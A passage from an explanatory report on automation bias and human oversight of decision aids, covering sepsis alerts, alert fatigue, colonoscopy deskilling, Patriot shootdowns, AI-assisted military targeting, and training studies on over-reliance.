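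A course could easily mislead trainees about such an aid. If half the practice patients had the condition, 90% of the alerts would be true, and trainees would be right to take nearly all of them seriously. On the ward, where they would use the same aid, only 2% of patients would have the condition.

The University of Michigan switched off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts early in the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the standard alert threshold, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were true, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of emergency departments. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 sepsis cases, it would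 catch about 23, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alerts.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

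| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Alerts that were true | Threshold score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

The second version did better than the first on every measure. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were true. But in most of these hospitals, at least three-quarters of the second version's alerts were still false. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, yet a smaller share of its alerts were true because the model's specificity was lower there. The thresholds also differed so much that a nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan would have to relearn what a score of 20 means.

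The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so the figures look worse when counted per score instead of per visit. By that count, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap. Counted per patient, 14.5% of alerts were true, but counted per prediction, only about 4% were, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

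Staff who stop reading these alerts still lose some early warnings of sepsis. The model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the earlier warning saved lives.

### How often doctors override alerts, and why

Hospital prescribing software can warn a doctor that two drugs interact or that the patient is allergic to one of them. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of such warnings and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. The rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and cites other recent studies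 with rates of 91% to 96%.

People usually blame alert fatigue for this, but the term covers at least two processes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort through, from desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The remedy for overload is fewer alerts, while changing how an old alert looks might help with desensitisation.

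Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for example that a patient was due a vaccine, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

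The researchers found no sign of desensitisation when they followed six new reminders over time. But this isn't strong evidence against desensitisation, because the clinics had used the same records system since 2003, and some clinicians may have tired of alerts long before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

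They also compared clinicians who received many alerts with clinicians who received few, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study that did find one. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, though the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

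If overload is the main cause, a short course could reveal some of the problem by giving trainees as many alerts as they will face at work. It couldn't reproduce a year of repeated alerts about the same patients. These repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders in New York and almost a third of the drug alerts.

Something similar happens to people who supervise AI agents, which often ask for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users grant so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

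### When an override is the right decision

A high override rate can reflect good judgement. In the example with 1,160 alerts, a doctor who overrode all 980 false ones and accepted all 180 true ones would have an override rate of 84%.

The override rate alone doesn't show which overrides were justified, so someone has to review the patients' records and judge each one.

Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied whether doctors were right to override medication alerts in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. That share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that looked only at its overall override rate would not know to worry about its kidney alerts.

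People sometimes override an alert after considering it. A doctor may prescribe two interacting drugs because the patient needs both, and then order extra blood tests. The software would log the same override for her as for a colleague who never read the warning.

Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can't replace this kind of review. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants said poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they didn't rely on them at all. Others said they dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. The same people might respond better to a well-timed alert, even if it were no more accurate.

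### Sending fewer alerts

Removing useless alerts is the most direct remedy, and some evidence supports it. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. They suggest starting with repeated alerts for the same patient. Removing those would spare a typical clinician in their study roughly 1,100 reminders a year, though some repeats are useful, such as when a patient still hasn't had an overdue test.

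Wong and colleagues modelled a rule that silences further sepsis alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but only a small share of the remaining alerts were true. It could also hide a real deterioration if a nurse had dismissed the first alert two hours earlier. Wong and colleagues recommend adding a check by a bedside nurse or a team discussion to separate true alerts from false ones.

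*Integrating clinical decision support systems* lists other proposals, all of which have worked only in single-site trials. Hospitals can rank alerts by severity, make doctors give a reason for overriding the most serious ones, or use machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to reject. The last proposal seems risky because if a tired doctor keeps dismissing kidney alerts that she should act on, the software may learn to stop showing them to her.

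### Why controllers may cope better with false alarms

Air traffic controllers have a system that alerts them when two aircraft are about to come too close, and many of its alerts are false. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, questioned whether this leads controllers to ignore true alerts. They analysed recordings of 495 conflict alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left more true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

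More than half of these alerts were true, a far higher share than for the sepsis model, so the result may not apply to a ward where one alert in seven is true. The controllers could also judge each alert independently, because they were watching the same aircraft on radar and could often see a conflict coming. A doctor, by contrast, may have to search a patient's record to find out whether a warning applies. A controller who could no longer spot conflicts herself would have to accept each alert without checking it or ignore it.

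### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI decision aids mark possible polyps on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

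*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

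After doctors began using the aid, their adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. On days when the aid was on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that looked only at the months after adoption would think the aid had raised detection by about three points, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it.

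Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline. The doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest change, but it gives no direct evidence that doctors overlooked more of them.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes, such as the centres' heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the extra workload could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three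 months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers later described the study as generating a hypothesis rather than proving one. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

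A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

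| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the aid's removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If using the aid gets doctors into the habit of looking less actively, that habit may fade once they stop using it. An earlier eye-tracking study offers some support for this, as it found that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the picture when they used such an aid.

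The Norwegian results don't exclude a real loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors did their last set of colonoscopies well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did fewer than 20 in the last phase.

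A three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and others is more reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who initially detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in their work without the aid, while the others showed no significant change. The Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, kept using the aid for some patients, so continued use can't fully explain the Polish result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the findings but notes that they come from a single centre and that the team included developers of the aid. Over three years, the doctors could also have improved for other reasons.

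Together, these studies make it doubtful that an aid quickly destroys an expert's skill at finding polyps. They do not rule out a smaller or temporary decline, which would still matter if the aid broke down during a busy week.

### Which flying skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

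Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This may mean that people keep such skills if they stay involved in what the automation is doing. But the researchers tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't show how good each pilot had been before years of automated flight.

The skills that seemed weaker are the ones a pilot needs to catch an error. A pilot who has kept rough track of her position will notice when a false satellite signal moves the aircraft 50 miles on the map. Skill at flying by hand doesn't help her until she has noticed the error. An airline that tested only whether its pilots could land by hand might therefore conclude that they had lost very little skill.

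### How lost skill lowers the catch rate

An operator who has lost skill can be as willing as ever to challenge the aid but less able to tell when she should. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity (d′) falls. If she notices that she is often wrong when she disagrees with the aid, she may sensibly defer to it more, which gives her even less practice at judging cases herself.

An accurate aid can hide a doctor's loss of skill. Suppose the head-scan aid finds 95 of every 100 bleeds, and the doctor at first spots four of the five it misses. Together they find 99. If her skill declines until she spots only two of the five, they still find 97. She now catches half as many of the bleeds the aid misses, but her department would see only a slight change in its results.

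The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked with the aid switched off. None directly measured how often doctors found a polyp that the aid had missed while it was on. The two are probably correlated, but a doctor who searches carefully when she knows the aid is off may search less carefully when it is on.

The problem could be greater for people who have never worked without an aid. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such users may never develop the basic job skills they would need to step in when the automation fails. They were writing about AI agents and did not run an experiment, but the reasoning applies to decision aids too. A trainee who always sees bleeds already marked gets little practice at finding one in an unmarked scan.

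There is hardly any direct evidence on this group. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. They found more polyps with the aid but showed no clear lasting gain after it was removed, so using it didn't obviously teach them to find the extra polyps themselves. The Japanese study didn't look at beginners separately.

Loss of skill weakens one of the better arguments for fast onboarding. The battle managers in the Air Force's trials already knew the job. If the next generation learns it with the aid always on, the same short course may produce operators who are equally fast but much worse at spotting a bad plan.

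### Practising without the aid

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at a task that a tool does reliably is not always harmful. An endoscopist using AI might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on making sure she has seen the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend scheduling work or simulation with the AI switched off, and recording separately how well staff perform with and without it.

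*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested airline pilots' manual flying and found that recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This suggests that regular practice matters and that an organisation can't rely on what its senior staff learned years ago. Pilots who had practised recently may also have differed in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that a particular practice schedule works.

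In medicine, nobody seems to have tested whether scheduled unaided practice prevents a loss of skill. In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without the aid after it was introduced, far more unaided work than most hospitals would schedule, yet their detection rate still fell. If the aid caused that fall, occasionally switching it off may not be enough. Practice might work better if doctors later learned what they had missed, which they rarely do after an ordinary colonoscopy.

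When an aid is good, some patients could be worse off if trainees practise on them without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with the aid and 31.9% before they had it. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this risk. A radiologist could read a set of old scans each month without the aid and then compare her readings with the confirmed diagnoses.

Separate records are sensible, but they would be slow to show a decline in one person. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after, more than all 19 Polish doctors did together in either period. A hospital could track the whole department, or use seeded errors to check for a decline over several months. For an individual doctor, a test on old cases with known answers would be quicker.

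## Human review under time pressure in combat

A doctor who still practices reading scans unaided can spend another minute on one that looks odd. In March 2003, the crew of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an object their computer had classified as an enemy missile. The object was a British aircraft returning to base. Most of the crew's evidence came from the same system they were supposed to be checking.

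### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object by comparing its flight with stored criteria, and the crew see a symbol for that classification. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire, so Patriot works much like a decision aid. In automatic mode, it fires at anything it has classified as a threat unless someone stops it.

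On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types found worldwide rather than the threat known to exist in Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

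The query was the crew's main check on the computer's classification, but it went unanswered, as it would have for either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. To tell which it was, the crew needed to know what else was flying nearby, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but a crew that waits may not survive if the target is a real missile.

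On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If that account is right, the officer thought there was still a decision to make about whether to fire, and how often she or anyone else caught the system's errors had little bearing on the outcome.

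The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the system had done well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but that it ran largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false threats alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

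The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. They would have scored well on an ordinary proficiency test for firing promptly.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He criticised rote drills that prepared crews for set routines but left them poorly prepared for situations that didn't fit them. Testing before the war had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, yet crews kept trusting it without examining when they should. Hawley also argued that the Army had misjudged how automation changes a job. Once the machine handles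 routine engagements, operators must supervise it and deal with the unusual ones, which takes more expertise than the old job did. It was tempting to train people less because Patriot looked easier to operate.

### The school in Minab

The Patriot crews were defending themselves against objects that seemed minutes or seconds away. Most fixed targets allow more time, in principle. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab while parents were still coming to collect their children.

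Reported death tolls differ. In *Pentagon Report*, published in March, Turse (2026) gave a figure of at least 175. Later that month, Livingstone (2026) gave at least 168 in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. In April, the local prosecutor revised the Iranian figure from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has since reported at least 157 deaths, including 123 children.

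Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Turse had reported in March that an early Pentagon inquiry blamed a US "targeting error". Also in March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that no US official has offered evidence for this. Airwars records that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

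The school stood less than 100 yards from that base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base. That pattern suggests somebody had chosen the school building as a target and makes a stray missile less likely.

Why anyone would choose this target is much less certain. An outside expert told the US broadcaster NPR that planners might not have updated their list, because they had thousands of targets across Iran to track (Brumfiel, 2026). Another possible reason is that Iran's navy had historically not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (New York Times, 2026). The file on this naval base may therefore have had less attention than those on missile sites.

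*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises news reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. These are separate failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer may have seen nothing on her screen to make her doubt the target. If somebody ignored a warning, that person had the right information and could have used it. Over-reliance on AI would mean that people accepted a recommendation they had the means to check.

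The AI in question is mainly Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used to choose targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that investigators had examined whether AI or other data tools were to blame. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to a Next Web report that month.

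Palantir and the officials could both be right. Suppose a software aid correctly displays an entry from a government database that lists a building as part of a naval base. The software has worked as designed. But if it displays a ten-year-old entry the same way as one from last week, the reviewer can't tell which entries need a second look. Whether the fault lies in the software, the database or the review depends partly on who was responsible for making sure the data was current, and nothing published so far settles the question.

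A reviewer who doubted the entry could have found other evidence. The Business Standard describes the school's website and years of activity online, and commercial satellite images showed the wall. This evidence was available without secret intelligence, but a reviewer would have needed time to look outside the targeting system and a reason to do so. If the map, the image and the description on her screen all come from the same old file, they will match, and she may mistake that for confirmation.

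Public reports don't establish how the people who reviewed this target had been trained, so the strike is not evidence that short training causes deaths. The Army was still developing its standardised Maven course in March, after the strike.

### How much time each target gets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have just over 14 minutes per target, if all ten positions were staffed day and night.

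The first day was the busiest. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, which would give ten reviewers working in parallel about 42 minutes per target.

These figures don't show how long anyone spent reviewing targets, so the strike rate can't prove that the review was hasty. Planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war, since some, such as naval bases, don't move. Ten people working eight hours a day for 30 days could have spent almost two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets.

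Reviewing early has a weakness, though, because the facts can change before the strike. A careful analyst who looked at the Minab compound in 2012 could have approved every building in it. By 2026, the target needed a recent check for changes, which might not take long. If it took five minutes to compare the latest satellite image with the file and search for the building's name, 1,000 targets would need about 83 hours of work, or 11 people for one eight-hour shift. That seems feasible for a war planned in advance. Such checks would be much harder for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes.

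Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, thinks the faster pace has real advantages but that analysts have to know when to question a machine's recommendation. She cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying that AI had helped cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. She also cites a general who credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This second case is a good use of speed, because a warning that arrives half an hour late may leave the crew dead, while a false one may only make them turn away for no reason. Saving 20 minutes of review is worth less for a target recommendation, because a false one can kill the wrong people.

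Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also worries that a flaw in the machine's design can have outsized effects because the machine combines so much of the intelligence. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much if they all saw the same combined intelligence.

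### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegation of very short reviews concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources also said a sample check had found the system was right about 90% of the time.

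If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male catches a mistake only when the marked person is a woman. A wrongly marked man would pass, so the check would miss most of the errors, however conscientiously the officer did it.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules. Outsiders can't use the public record to check either account against logs of the reviews. Reviewers could also have approved targets in 20 seconds even though the rules required independent examination.

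One officer told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that rate, even 90 targets would take only half an hour. He may have had many other duties, but on these figures the number of targets alone didn't require such quick checks. Commanders who accept a 20-second check have decided how much they value human judgment, and a faster computer or a longer day for the officer wouldn't change that.

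### Maven's early use in Somalia

Longer records might show whether targeting aids make strikes safer for civilians overall. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. The headline refers to increased civilian harm after AI arrived, but the analysis supports a weaker claim, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm.

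A comparison of the years before and after 2017 can't isolate the effect of the Maven software, because US policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules meant to protect civilians there. The US military reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians even without AI. Maven may also have prevented some deaths, and the policy change may have hidden that benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that didn't.

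Shabibi also retells a case from Syria, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor called Barakat, who lost an arm, says he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

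There was a vehicle, so a test of the software would score that detection as correct. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterwards, in judging that the people inside were a threat. Software that finds more vehicles gives a commander more of these judgements to make in the same time.

### Human error and checking afterwards

People also make fatal mistakes without AI. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes before it was shot down.

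The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In the Patriot shootdowns, people believed a computer that was wrong, whereas people on the *Vincennes* misread or misremembered correct data under stress. The ship's large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing successive altitudes.

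Defenders of decision aids can fairly cite this case, because a modern aid could have compared the aircraft's path with the airline timetable and shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing. Removing the aid wouldn't have saved the passengers, and a human decision made in a few minutes during a gunfight is a poor safety standard for machines. But the case also gives reason to doubt that a person is a reliable last check on a machine under the same conditions, since a crew that can misread correct data may do no better at spotting false data.

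Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that merely copies the way militaries already work can make that kind of error faster. He thinks checking decisions afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes them, because without checks a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He adds that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

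Review after a strike cannot help the people already killed, but it is the only way to find out which approved targets were wrong. Without it, nobody can calculate a catch rate for live operations. It also has fewer weaknesses than review before a strike, because investigators have weeks instead of seconds and can use images of the damage, witnesses and local records that never passed through the targeting system. An outdated entry found in one file can prompt a search for similar ones before the next strike.

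Some of this work began early in the Minab case. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and, citing CNN, that a related intelligence review was delayed. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon may have corrected its target files and told its operators what went wrong, but by 26 November it had not published the findings.

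## Which kinds of training improve error detection

The content of a training course matters as well as its length. The Patriot crews of 2003 were fully trained, but they had practised reacting quickly to threats, not recognising false alarms. More hours of the same drills might only have made them quicker to fire at the wrong aircraft.

Many short courses mostly teach people to use the software's functions. Others add warnings about the aid's limits, examples of its errors, practice with an aid that fails, or scenarios that trainees can't predict. Some kinds of training reduce automation bias, including in experiments that Manzey helped to run, even if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that no training fully prevents it.

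### Lessons about AI

A lesson on how AI works and where it goes wrong is the easiest thing to add to a short course. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very light version in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose some final-year secondary pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

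Pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce that share, but it did lead pupils to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

A longer lesson seems to have worked better than Puppart and Aru's text. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 116 pupils did a science task with a language model, and those who had taken a two-hour lesson on AI two days earlier judged its answers more accurately. The two studies used different tasks, though, so it isn't clear that the extra time explains the better result.

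Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That course was more than three times as long as the Army's basic Maven course. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

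Doctors given error-free chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

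In the trial, 20 hours of general instruction, including some on critical evaluation, did not prevent serious harm from wrong advice. The course may still have reduced the harm, but every participant had taken it, so testing this would require a comparison group without the training who received the same flawed advice. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points overall where these doctors lost 14, in which case the course halved the harm, or they might have lost 14 too.

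A companion trial has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained in using language models diagnosed written cases with or without access to one. Those with access scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others. The paper presents this as a reason to teach doctors about AI, but both groups had received the training, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, not the effect of the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must also have not used some of its good advice.

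### Practising with an aid that fails

People may take a warning more seriously after they have seen the aid fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in Manzey and colleagues' experiment on early and late failures. They first learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On a second day, they practised for an hour with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs.

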